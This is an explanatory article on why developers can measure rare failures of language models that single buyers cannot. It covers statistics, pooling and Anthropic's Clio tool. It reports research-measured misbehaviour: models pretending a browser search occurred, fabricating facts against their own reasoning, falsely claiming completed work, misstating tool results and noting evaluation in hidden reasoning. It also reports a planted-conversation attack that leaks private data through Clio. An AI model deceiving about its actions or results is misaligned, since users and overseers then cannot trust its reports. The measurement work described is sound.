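# What AI developers and individual buyers can each learn about rare model failures

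## What does a developer see that a single buyer does not?

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build large language models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and sell access to them. Developers and the organisations that buy access both learn about a model's faults largely by watching it work, but developers see far more of that work. The difference matters most for faults that appear only a few times, or a few dozen times, in 100,000 responses. A developer can count these faults, while a customer of ordinary size may go months without seeing one, or may see one and be unable to tell whether it was a fluke.

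Calculator hacking is one such fault. ChatGPT has a browser tool for searching the web, and occasionally the model uses it to do a sum and then behaves as though it had run a search, so the user believes a search took place. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports 35.2 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. At that rate, a company that sent the model 5,000 requests a month would expect about 1.8 cases a month. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, sampled roughly 700,000 conversations from two weeks of use, and the same rate would give about 246 cases in that sample.

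The comparison only illustrates the arithmetic, because the researchers studied consumer ChatGPT traffic. They left out ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding product Codex, and the API, which businesses use to build a model into their own software. A business might encounter calculator hacking more or less often than 35.2 times in 100,000, or never.

A buyer is an organisation that pays for access to a model and uses it in its own work or products. Its exposure is the number of interactions it has had with a given version of the model. A developer's exposure is the number of interactions all its users have had with that version. The failure rate is the number of responses per 100,000 that show a defined fault. Developers calculate it from usage telemetry, which consists of their records of how people use their deployed models and how the models respond, and the measurements they make from those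 records.

### From one failure to a rate

Before anyone knows a failure rate, the failure has to occur, someone has to recognise it, and someone has to work out how common it is.

Whether an observer encounters a failure depends mostly on how many interactions it has with the model. GPT-5.4 falsely claimed to have completed a task or answered a question in 259.1 of every 100,000 responses. A buyer with 5,000 interactions a month would get about 13 such responses a month, and could find them without OpenAI's help by checking its results. Responses that praised or assisted extremist causes occurred at a rate of 4.6 per 100,000, so the same buyer would get an average of 0.23 a month, or about one every four months.

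A failure can occur without anyone noticing. The model may well get the sum right when it uses the browser as a calculator, and an employee who receives a correct figure has little reason to ask where it came from. Developers miss failures too. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1 in late 2025, and Williams and colleagues showed only in hindsight that an automated audit would have caught it before release. Anthropic warned investors of a similar problem in the prospectus it filed in October 2026, writing that emergent capabilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed" (quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, 2026).

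Some patterns are visible only across many users. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), which introduced a tool for sorting conversations into topics, described a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce search-engine spam. No single conversation broke the company's rules. This was misuse by customers, not a model failure, but a model fault that looks harmless in each instance could go unnoticed in the same way.

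Measuring how common a failure is requires counting all interactions as well as the failures. Two bad responses among 500 are a rate of 400 per 100,000, while two among 50,000 are a rate of 4 per 100,000. A buyer that remembers two bad responses but kept no count of the rest cannot tell which rate is closer to the truth. It would also have to check the responses that nobody complained about. OpenAI's researchers did this with graders, which are language models used to label the last response in each sampled conversation for 20 kinds of fault. The researchers acknowledge that the graders are imperfect, but they cover the whole sample, including conversations that left the user content.

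### The scale on each side

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, reported that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users. In December, Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) again reported more than 1.2 billion, with over 100 million people paying across consumer and business plans.

A hypothetical buyer, an insurer that uses a model to summarise claims and draft replies, has 5,000 interactions a month. If each of OpenAI's weekly users had just one interaction a week, the company would handle about 5.2 billion a month, roughly a million times as many.

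In practice, the developer's advantage is smaller than a factor of a million, because several model versions share the traffic and OpenAI examines only part of it. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases, all from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 came from a two-week period in which the insurer would have had about 2,300 interactions, so OpenAI's sample was some 300 times as large. The developer can enlarge its sample whenever it chooses to pay for more grading, while the insurer would have to find more claims to process.

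Business traffic alone is vast. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported that its APIs were processing more than 15 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute. At a generous 10,000 tokens per exchange, that is 1.5 million exchanges a minute, or 300 times what the insurer produces in a month. However, some buyers' contracts forbid the developer from keeping and studying their traffic.

Buyers also differ widely in how much they spend. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, and more than 1,900 that each brought in at least $1 million. A customer in the larger group may well have enough traffic to measure rare faults by itself, if it grades the responses it receives.

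The insurer's position is closer to that of a developer that has not yet released its model. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* points out that a test before release might cover thousands of examples, while a model in service might handle billions of queries a day. A trick for getting past the model's safeguards can fail in thousands of test attempts and still work once in a million. A buyer's month-long trial before signing a contract is about the same size as a pre-release test, so a trial with no failures does not rule out rare ones either.

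### What each party holds

The number of interactions is only one of the things that separate the two.

| | Developer | Buyer with 5,000 interactions a month |
|---|---|---|
| Number of interactions | Billions a month over all users, of which it may grade hundreds of thousands | 5,000 a month |
| Variety of uses | Thousands of kinds of task | The few tasks for which it bought the model |
| Knowledge of real-world outcomes | Slight; the record usually ends with the conversation | Often good; it uses the result and bears the consequences |
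| Access to the model's reasoning | Full | The raw reasoning is usually unavailable |
| Ability to compare versions | Can run the same graders on each version's traffic | Can compare its own experience before and after a change, with few failures to go on |

A developer receives a wide variety of requests, so it sees faults that only unusual requests trigger. When Anthropic sorted a million conversations with Claude, web and mobile app development made up over 10% of them, teaching and learning more than 7%, and business strategy and operations nearly 6%. There were also thousands of smaller groups, including dream interpretation and crossword hints. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reported that people on individual plans use ChatGPT for a broader range of tasks over time.

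The developer's average is also a poor guide for any particular buyer. Suppose a fault has an overall rate of 20 per 100,000 and arises only in summaries of insurance claims, which make up 1% of all traffic. Within those summaries the rate is 2,000 per 100,000. An insurer that used the model only to produce 5,000 of these summaries a month would encounter about 100 faults, and could judge its own risk better from them than from the average. A buyer's narrow experience is therefore sometimes the more useful evidence. The insurer also hears from the claimant when a summary has left out something important.

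A developer can read a model's reasoning, which matters because some faults are defined by what that reasoning contains. The GPT-5 models in OpenAI's study write out a chain of thought before they answer, and OpenAI does not publish the raw text. The most frequent fault on the researchers' list, at 322.3 per 100,000, was fabricating facts, which they defined as presenting information as true when the chain of thought indicates that it is not. An insurer would see the false statement but could not tell it from an ordinary error.

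It is less certain how much the reasoning helps in measuring failure rates. Williams and colleagues also estimated rates from a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations, once with graders that could read the chain of thought and once with graders that could not. For the faults involving deceptive or otherwise misaligned behaviour, the estimates missed the true production rates by an average factor of 2.5 with the reasoning and 3.1 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

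Comparisons between versions show the developer's advantage more clearly. Calculator hacking rose from 11.0 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 35.2 with GPT-5.4. At the same rates, a buyer with 5,000 interactions a month would go from about one case every two months to nearly two a month, a change the buyer could easily mistake for chance. A larger change in a more common fault would be easier to notice. Misstating or inventing the results of tools rose from 65.0 to 206.8 per 100,000, which for the same buyer would be a rise from about three cases a month to ten.

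Even then, the buyer could not be sure that the new version was the cause. In OpenAI's earlier GPT-5 releases, the typical fault varied more from week to week within a release than between one release and the next. The researchers caution that changes to the models' standing instructions, among other adjustments, make that comparison less reliable. A buyer would find it even harder to separate the causes, because it may not know when the developer made such changes.

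Buyers cannot close these gaps by asking to see the records. Conversations are private, and OpenAI has written that the most informative evidence about how leading models behave relies on data that often only their developers hold.

### Why rarity matters for the price

A buyer that cannot observe a model's failure rate cannot pay more for a lower one. Two models might do the insurer's work equally well, except that one fails 5 times in 100,000 responses and the other 35 times. Over 5,000 interactions a month, the insurer would expect 0.25 failures from the first and 1.75 from the second. If each failure costs $200 to fix, the better model is worth $300 a month more. But an insurer that cannot tell them apart will offer the same price for both, and the developer that spent money to lower its model's failure rate will recover none of it from this customer.

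Large buyers might reduce the problem. If buyers with millions of interactions can measure the difference and insist on the better model, small buyers of the same model benefit without measuring anything. This helps small buyers only to the extent that they use the model in similar ways and care about the same faults. An insurer, for example, may learn little from a software company's traffic.

Economists distinguish between search qualities, which buyers can check before purchase, experience qualities, which they learn through use, and credence qualities, which remain hard to judge even after use.

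A model's list price is a search quality, and how well it usually writes is an experience quality. The rate of a rare failure can be an experience quality or a credence quality, depending on the buyer. A firm with millions of graded interactions learns the rate through use, while for the insurer it stays close to a credence quality. The buyer must also be able to recognise the fault, since otherwise no amount of use will reveal it.

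Small buyers together have the evidence that each one lacks. A group of 140 buyers the insurer's size would produce 700,000 interactions in a month, as many as OpenAI sampled for GPT-5.4. The developer has the pooled evidence, meaning what can be inferred from many users' combined interactions, because all those interactions pass through its systems. This evidence could reach buyers by three routes.

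One route is disclosure, in which the developer publishes what it has measured. The rate for calculator hacking became public this way, and Williams and colleagues suggest that developers include predicted and observed failure rates in their system cards, the documents they publish with a model to report its evaluations and safeguards. Another is the incident report, an account of a particular failure that someone files where others can read it. It can teach a buyer to recognise a fault it would have overlooked, but the buyer can't calculate a rate from it without a denominator. The third is reputation, which builds up as buyers talk to one another, read reviews and notice which models their competitors keep or drop. It doesn't require the developer's consent, but it reflects only failures that somebody noticed and thought worth mentioning.

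## How many interactions does it take to notice a rare failure?

At the rate for consumer ChatGPT, the insurer with 5,000 interactions a month would encounter calculator hacking 1.8 times a month on average. It would see three or four cases in some months and none in others, and after a month with none it might conclude that the model doesn't have the fault.

### The chance of meeting a failure

Let p be the probability that a single response shows the fault, so that a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 means p = 0.000352. The probability that a response is free of the fault is 1 − p. If responses are independent of one another, the probability that n of them are all free of it is (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one failure is therefore:

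1 − (1 − p)^n

If each interaction has one response, the insurer's chance of a month without calculator hacking is (1 − 0.000352)^5,000, or about 17%, so it has an 83% chance of encountering at least one case. Williams and colleagues measured unsafe help with self-harm or suicide at 3.7 per 100,000. At that rate, the insurer has a 17% chance of encountering a case in a given month.

The table applies the formula to some of the rates measured for GPT-5.4. Because they come from consumer chat, they only illustrate the arithmetic.

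| Fault | Rate per 100,000 | Expected cases in 5,000 | Chance of at least one in 5,000 | Interactions for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 322.3 | 16.1 | Over 99.9% | 930 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 3.2 | 96% | 4,700 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.8 | 83% | 8,500 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 17.6 | 0.9 | 59% | 17,000 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 8.3 | 0.4 | 34% | 36,000 |
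| Unsafe help with self-harm | 3.7 | 0.2 | 17% | 81,000 |

The chance of noticing a failure falls steeply as failures become rarer, even over a fairly narrow range of rates. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often a faulty model would get through 5,000 independent trials without a single failure. The figure is 0.7% for a model that fails 100 times in 100,000, 60.7% for one that fails 10 times in 100,000, and 95.1% for one that fails once in 100,000.

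### What a clean record rules out

A buyer that has met no failures can still put an upper limit on the rate. It looks for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 5,000 interactions without a failure, the 95% upper limit is 3/5,000, or 60 per 100,000.

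Fourteen of the 20 faults that OpenAI tracked in GPT-5.4 had rates below 60 per 100,000, so a month without seeing one of them gives the insurer little reason to think its model is free of it. The other six were fabricating facts, falsely claiming to have finished a task, concealing uncertainty, misstating tool results, disallowed sexual content and harassment. If the insurer checked properly for these six and found none, it could reasonably conclude that they are less common in its work than in ChatGPT.

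People can easily mistake the upper limit for an estimate. In drug safety, the rule helps assign a frequency to side effects discovered only after a drug goes on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make some side effects look more frequent than they are. A buyer would make the same mistake by recording a model's failure rate as 250 per 100,000 after a first week of 1,200 interactions without a failure.

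The rule also works for part of a buyer's traffic, though the limit is looser. If 500 of the insurer's 5,000 interactions are letters refusing a claim, a month with no failures among them only shows that their failure rate is probably below 600 per 100,000.

### Comparing two versions

It takes much more evidence to tell whether a new version is worse than the old one. Calculator hacking, for example, more than tripled, from 11.0 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 35.2 with GPT-5.4. Yet if the insurer used each version for a month, the newer version would produce no more cases than the older one about a third of the time.

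Seeing exactly one case in a month is almost no evidence about which of these two rates applies, because the probability of that is 32% at the lower rate and 30% at the higher. A month with no cases is more informative. Its probability is 58% at the lower rate and 17% at the higher, which favours the lower rate by about 3.4 to 1.

Kaur shows that either a failure or a clean result can be the stronger evidence, depending on how common the fault would be, though people usually treat only the failure as informative. In a test of 520 prompts meant to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate, a clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure. When the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure provides 1.7 times as much evidence as a clean result.

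To plan a comparison, statisticians usually ask for 80% power at the 5% level. This means an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists, and a 5% chance of finding one when there is none. The number of interactions needed for each version is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a two-sided 5% level and 80% power. With p₁ = 0.00011 and p₂ = 0.000352, the part in square brackets is about 0.000462 and the squared difference is about 0.0000000586. The formula gives about 62,000 interactions for each version, or just over a year per version at 5,000 a month. It also matches the 4,670 prompts per model that Kaur reports for distinguishing 1% from 0.5%.

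The number of interactions needed depends heavily on the size of the change. Misstated tool results rose from 65.0 to 206.8 per 100,000, and detecting that rise takes about 10,600 interactions per version, or two months of the insurer's work. Harassment rose from 56.0 to 63.4 per 100,000, and detecting that reliably would take about 1.7 million interactions per version, more than the 1.3 million conversations OpenAI analysed across all four releases. The developer would therefore also find it hard to detect small changes in rare faults unless it graded more traffic.

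### Failures that nobody recognises

The calculations so far assume that the insurer recognises every failure it meets. If it recognises only a share s of them, it notices failures at a rate of s × p, and its chance of noticing at least one in n interactions falls to 1 − (1 − sp)^n. The upper limit on p after n interactions with no noticed failures rises from 3/n to 3/(sn).

Medical researchers have the same difficulty with trials that report no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for side effects.

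A company can check its product regularly and still miss most of the faults. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an assistant that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. They ran test conversations of several turns each and compared the product's automated quality check with a full review by people. In one batch, the reviewers found nine recurring faults, and the check had caught two of them. In another batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the check had flagged nothing.

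The language model that assessed the 220 conversations wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, most of them about the assistant mishandling a customer's confirmation of an order. But the check that decided whether a conversation passed did not use these notes. A conversation failed only if the assistant crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule.

The two-out-of-nine figure is imprecise because it comes from so few cases, and it is a share of recurring faults, not of individual failures. If the insurer recognised the same share, 22%, of its calculator-hacking cases, it would notice about 0.4 a month instead of 1.8, and its chance of noticing at least one in a month would fall from 83% to 32%. If it noticed none in a month, the upper limit would be 270 per 100,000 instead of 60.

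The share is zero for some faults. One example from OpenAI's list is a statement in the model's hidden chain of thought that it is being evaluated.

### False alarms

A buyer that reviews a model's responses more aggressively will catch more failures but also flag responses that have nothing wrong with them. When failures are rare, these false alarms soon outnumber the real failures it catches.

Suppose the insurer's reviewer, whether a person or a grader, catches 90% of calculator-hacking cases and wrongly flags 1% of good responses. If 100,000 responses include 35.2 real cases, the reviewer catches about 32 of them and also flags about 1,000 of the 99,965 good responses. About 32 of the roughly 1,031 flags are correct, or 3%.

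In a month of 5,000 interactions, this comes to about 52 flags, of which one or two are real failures. Someone at the insurer could read all 52 responses in an afternoon and identify the real ones. But if the insurer counted every flag as a failure, it would get a rate of 1,031 per 100,000, about 29 times the true rate.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, dealt with this problem at Pinterest, where they use a language model to estimate how much of what users see breaks the site's rules. If θ is the true rate, r the share of real violations that the model catches and f the share of acceptable items that it wrongly flags, then:

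measured rate = rθ + f(1 − θ)

When θ is small, f matters much more than r. With violations in 0.1% of views, a false-positive rate of just 0.1% makes about half of all detections wrong. Rearranging the formula gives a correction:

θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

The correction works at Pinterest's scale but would do little for the insurer. The insurer's monthly count of 52 flags would vary by about seven through chance alone, and fewer than two of those flags would come from real cases. Even if it knew r and f exactly, its corrected estimate of 35 per 100,000 would have a standard error of about 160. Zhang and colleagues point out that no correction can recover the true rate if the check flags nothing, as happened with the coffee brand.

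### Repeated prompts

The formulas also assume that each interaction is an independent test, but a business tends to send similar requests over and over. If the insurer uses one template for every windscreen claim, it learns less about the model from the thousandth claim than from the first.

Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. If interactions fall into groups of m similar prompts, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, then:

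design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of interactions divided by the design effect. It is roughly the number of independent interactions that would carry the same information. If ρ is zero, it equals the actual number of interactions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) notes that each group counts as a single observation when ρ is one.

*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, put 120 prompts to four models, five times each. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was 0.258, so the design effect was 5.9, and the 2,400 responses gave about as much information as 407 independent ones.

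Suppose the insurer's 5,000 interactions come from 200 templates, each used 25 times, with a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 3.4 and the effective sample is about 1,470. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of about 200 per 100,000 after a clean month, instead of 60. Kaur cautions that using the effective sample here is only a rough approximation, though it correctly raises the limit, because correlation always makes a clean record more likely.

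Repetition doesn't change the average number of failures. The insurer would still expect 1.8 cases of calculator hacking a month on average, but they would tend to cluster, with several in a month when a troublesome kind of claim is common, then many months with none.

Repeating a prompt can be useful because a model may answer it well one time and badly the next. Broadwater (2026) gave models identical prompts many times in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, and found that models with similar scores on a brief test can fail at quite different rates when prompts are repeated. Broadwater treats the answers as independent for convenience and acknowledges that this may understate the uncertainty.

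### When a rare fault is common for one buyer

Narrow use can also make a fault easier for the buyer to notice, as with the fault confined to claim summaries. Suppose a fault arises only in one kind of task, which makes up a share w of all the model's traffic and a share v of the buyer's. If the fault's overall rate is p, its rate within that task is p/w, and the buyer's rate is p × v/w. The fault is more common for this buyer than for users in general whenever v is larger than w.

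A fault might have an overall rate of 3.7 per 100,000 interactions but arise only when the model compares two versions of a contract. If such comparisons are 2% of all traffic and half of the insurer's, the insurer's rate is 25 times the average, or 92.5 per 100,000. The insurer would expect 4.6 cases a month, with a 99% chance of at least one, while a buyer that never uses the model to compare contracts would see none.

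The rate of a rare failure can differ greatly between uses. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for real conversations in which a language model might undermine a person's grasp of reality or their own judgement. Severe forms appeared in 10 to 100 of every 100,000 conversations. The risk was minimal in software development, which made up about 40% of use, and was concentrated in conversations about personal decisions and relationships. The average rate would therefore be too high for a software company and too low for a counselling service.

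A fault can depend on something much narrower than the kind of task, such as a single number in a problem. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, gave three small models many variants of the same school mathematics problems, changing only the names and numbers. On a problem about a juggler's golf balls, one model made 82% of its errors when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Each of the other two models also had a problem in which a single value accounted for most of its errors, 86% for one model and 81% for the other.

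If business tasks behave in the same way, a buyer whose standard template contains the value that triggers a failure will see that failure repeatedly, while buyers who don't use that value won't see it at all. The first buyer would soon find the fault but could badly overestimate how often the model fails elsewhere.

A buyer that suspects what triggers a fault can test for it directly instead of waiting for it to appear. Kim and colleagues concentrated their tests on the inputs most likely to cause failures and then corrected for that selection, which in the best case cut the number of responses they needed by a factor of 156. But they knew the right answer to every problem and could generate as many variants as they liked. An insurer could do something similar for calculations on a claim, but summaries would be harder because someone has to read the file to tell whether the model left anything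 out.

### Pooling a hundred buyers

If 100 buyers of the insurer's size put their records together, they would have 500,000 interactions a month.

| | One buyer | 100 buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit after a clean month, per 100,000 | 60 | 0.6 |
| Expected monthly cases of a fault at 3.7 per 100,000 | 0.2 | 18.5 |
| Chance of meeting that fault in a month | 17% | Practically 100% |
| Time needed on each version to tell 11.0 from 35.2 per 100,000 | Just over a year | Under four days |
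| Rate at which a new kind of fault would stand out in a month, per 100,000 | 400 | 4 |

The last row concerns faults that nobody has thought to look for. One odd response is easy to dismiss, so a new fault has to appear several times before anyone recognises a pattern. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would pick up any new kind of fault that appeared at least ten times in their sample. For them to be confident of seeing ten cases, the expected number had to be about 20, or 2.86 per 100,000 in a sample of 700,000 conversations. By the same standard, a fault would have to occur 400 times per 100,000 conversations for one buyer to notice it in a month, and none of the 20 faults on OpenAI's list was that common in GPT-5.4.

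The table treats all 500,000 interactions as independent, but interactions from the same buyer resemble each other. With 5,000 interactions per buyer, even a very small correlation matters. If it were 0.001, the design effect would be about 6 and the effective sample about 83,000, which gives an upper limit of 3.6 per 100,000 after a month with no failures. That is still far below the limit of 60 per 100,000 for a single buyer. Because of this correlation, a pool with the same total traffic gains more from having many buyers than from having a few large ones.

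Pooling doesn't correct errors that all the members share. If none of them can recognise a fault, the pool will still count zero cases. With the reviewer who wrongly flags 1% of good responses, the pool would collect about 5,000 false alarms on calculator hacking a month and 158 real cases. It could subtract the false alarms if it knew the reviewer's false-positive rate exactly. But if it believed the rate was 0.9% when it was really 1%, it would calculate a failure rate of 147 per 100,000 instead of 35. A pool therefore has to devote some of its effort to checking its reviewer.

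### Starting again with each version

A count of failures applies to the version of the model that produced them. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, 11 of the 20 failure rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Hateful content rose from 17.8 to 39.0 per 100,000, while needless requests for confirmation fell from 45.0 to 17.6. A buyer's clean record with the old version is some evidence about the new one, but the buyer can't simply combine the counts from the two versions.

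New versions also come out faster than a small buyer can gather evidence about them. OpenAI's samples of GPT-5 traffic run from 7 August to 11 November 2025, those of GPT-5.1 from 12 November to 9 December, and those of GPT-5.2 from 11 December. An insurer that changed versions on the same dates would have had about 16,000 interactions with GPT-5 and 4,600 with GPT-5.1. It would need 81,000 interactions with one version, which would take 16 months, to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs 3.7 times in 100,000 interactions. The pool of 100 buyers would reach 81,000 interactions in five days.

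The insurer could keep adding to its count by staying on an older version for as long as the developer offers it. It would learn more about that version's faults, but would miss any improvements in the newer one.

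## How does a developer find rare failures in its usage data?

A developer's traffic contains many rare failures, but people can't read enough of it to find them. By 2024, users were sending Claude millions of messages a day. Reading even part of this would let Anthropic's staff see private conversations and some distressing material. Developers therefore have language models do most of the reading. A model can group conversations so that analysts see what turns up, or it can act as a grader and count instances of a fault the developer has already defined. Anthropic's Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", is the best-documented tool for grouping.

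### How Clio sorts conversations

Clio starts with a random sample. For its main published analysis, Anthropic drew one million conversations from 17 to 24 October 2024. A small, cheap model read each conversation and answered fixed questions, such as what task the user wanted done, or how worrying the conversation was on a scale of 1 to 5. Anthropic calls these answers facets. Ordinary software computes facets that need no judgement, such as the number of turns.

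One of Anthropic's examples comes from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A user wanted a caption for a video about why small businesses should use video marketing. The model summarised this as a request for a social media caption about the benefits of digital marketing.

Clio then turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers. The k-means algorithm places k centres among the embeddings and assigns each conversation to the nearest one, which produces k clusters, where k can be many thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact number secret because an abuser could use it to work out how much traffic they could send without it standing out as a separate cluster.

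A larger model names each cluster and describes it in two sentences. It reads 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and 50 from just outside it, so that the name reflects what sets the cluster apart. The video caption went into a cluster about writing social media captions. Clio also arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, where captions come under social media content, which comes under digital marketing. Analysts can browse the hierarchy as a tree or a map, and colour it by another facet, such as the share of requests that Claude refused.

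There are four privacy checks along the way:

1. The model that summarises conversations has instructions to leave out names, places and other identifying details.
2. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
3. The model that names the clusters has instructions to leave out private information.
4. Another model reads the names and descriptions, and removes any cluster that could identify a person or a small organisation.

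Anthropic tested these checks on 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. A language model also made these judgements, and it was right on 98% of a separate set of 1,237 test examples.

### How accurate the sorting is

Anthropic's staff checked the stages by hand. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate and found that about 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster didn't clearly belong there. Most summary errors occurred in long conversations that covered several topics, where the model sometimes left out some of the user's requests. A failure in a minor part of a long conversation could therefore be left out of the summary at the first step.

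Anthropic also tested the whole process on 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, generated from 20 known topics. Clio grouped the conversations into its own clusters, then matched each cluster to one of the 20 topics. It placed 94% of the conversations correctly, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set of conversations about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, it placed 84% correctly. Anthropic attributes part of the drop to overlapping categories and to Claude's tendency to avoid writing realistic examples.

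These results are good evidence that Clio can measure broad topics, but little evidence that it can find rare failures. The 20 topics averaged nearly 1,000 conversations each, or about 5,000 per 100,000. The test was also about what users asked for, whereas failures occur in the model's answers.

The published results cover only Claude's Free and Pro users. Anthropic excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, so the results don't describe business use. Anthropic also runs Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations, but only a few authorised staff see those results.

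### What a minimum cluster size hides

The minimum size protects people whose conversations are unusual, but it also removes unusual failures. Anthropic hasn't published the minimum, so the calculation here assumes 50 conversations, the example given in *CLIOPATRA*, a study of Clio's privacy (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026).

If the minimum is m conversations and the sample contains N, a fault must occur in at least m/N of conversations to reach the minimum on average. With m = 50 and N = 1,000,000, this is 5 per 100,000. The table shows how many cases each sample would contain at the rates OpenAI measured for GPT-5.4 in consumer ChatGPT, assuming one response per conversation.

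| Conversations in sample | Rate needed for 50 cases, per 100,000 | Calculator hacking | Claiming to work in the background | Unsafe help with self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50 | 35 | 8 | 4 |
| 250,000 | 20 | 88 | 21 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 | 352 | 83 | 37 |
| 2,000,000 | 2.5 | 704 | 166 | 74 |

In a sample of a million conversations, the 37 cases of unsafe help with self-harm would fall short of the minimum, so Clio would discard them. A larger sample would solve this. Anthropic estimated that Clio cost $48.81 per 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices, so a second million would add less than $500.

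However, the table assumes that every case of a fault lands in the same cluster. Anthropic's main analysis grouped conversations by task, and calculator hacking could happen in a household budget, a homework problem or a recipe. If the 352 cases of calculator hacking were spread evenly over 20 clusters, each would have about 18, and analysts would see clusters about budgets and recipes with no sign of a fault. They could avoid this by having the model describe anything that went wrong in each conversation and then clustering those descriptions. But they would first have to suspect that responses were going wrong.

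The minimum number of accounts can also hide a fault that affects only one customer. Suppose a fault arises only with one insurer's claim template and occurs in 60 of the sampled conversations. Those conversations would meet the minimum of 50, but Clio would still discard the cluster because they all come from one customer. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that the thresholds also protect small groups of customers. A business wouldn't want its work to appear in a usage report.

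For safety work, Anthropic uses a version of Clio without the minimum cluster sizes or the final privacy check. Its results can be traced to individual accounts, so privacy depends on restricting who sees them. This version found the network of accounts producing search-engine spam. Anthropic also used it when releasing a model that could operate a computer, because the company expected that it had missed some risks.

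Even without a minimum cluster size, a single failure is easy to miss. The model that names a cluster reads only 50 of its summaries and is told to choose a name that fits most of them. In a cluster of 100 conversations, one bad response has a 50% chance of being among those 50, and even then it wouldn't affect the name. Anthropic acknowledges that Clio isn't useful for finding rare patterns such as a single case of extreme misuse.

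### What Anthropic has built since

Anthropic has renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and started to let outsiders use it. In spring 2026, researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that tests AI models, designed their own studies, and Anthropic ran them. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of companies hold most of the data on real-world use, and that the analyses they publish often answer their own questions.

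Each team received results from about 250,000 conversations. METR's came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, and spanned the release of a new model so that METR could compare usage before and after. As in 2024, Anthropic left out Team, Enterprise and API customers. Its staff reviewed every cluster by hand before sharing it. If each cluster had to contain at least 50 conversations, a fault that occurred in fewer than 20 per 100,000 conversations would not appear in results from a sample of this size.

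In October 2026, Anthropic gave large customers a related tool for their own traffic. *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (Anthropic, 2026) describes reports that show a company what work its staff do with Claude. According to Finance.ua's *Anthropic представила інструменти, які дозволяють компаніям бачити, що саме вони отримують*, Claude analyses a sample of the company's transcripts, groups them by type of work and shows where things went wrong, such as a failed tool call. This could help a buyer recognise failures it had overlooked, but it doesn't increase the buyer's exposure to rare failures.

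### The cost of a formal privacy guarantee

Clio's privacy checks depend on language models following instructions, and an attacker can get around them. Annamalai and colleagues ran their own copy of Clio on artificial medical conversations and planted chats written to end up in the same cluster as the target's. The planted chats brought the cluster up to the minimum size and led the model to reveal the target's details in the cluster's description. The researchers recovered the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases. Anthropic reported that outside testers couldn't identify any users in the data from its 2026 pilot, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that this audit didn't cover attackers who plant conversations.

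Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. Let x be a set of conversations, x′ the same set with one conversation added or removed, and M the process that produces the published results. M is differentially private if, for any set of possible results E:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here ε limits how much any one conversation can affect the results, and δ is a usually tiny allowance for exceptions. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 1, adding or removing a conversation can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most about 2.7, apart from δ.

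*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool like Clio with this guarantee. The tool adds random noise when it places the cluster centres and when it counts the conversations in each cluster, and it skips clusters whose noisy count is too low. A language model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The tool adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes the cluster's description from the most common keywords, without access to any conversations.

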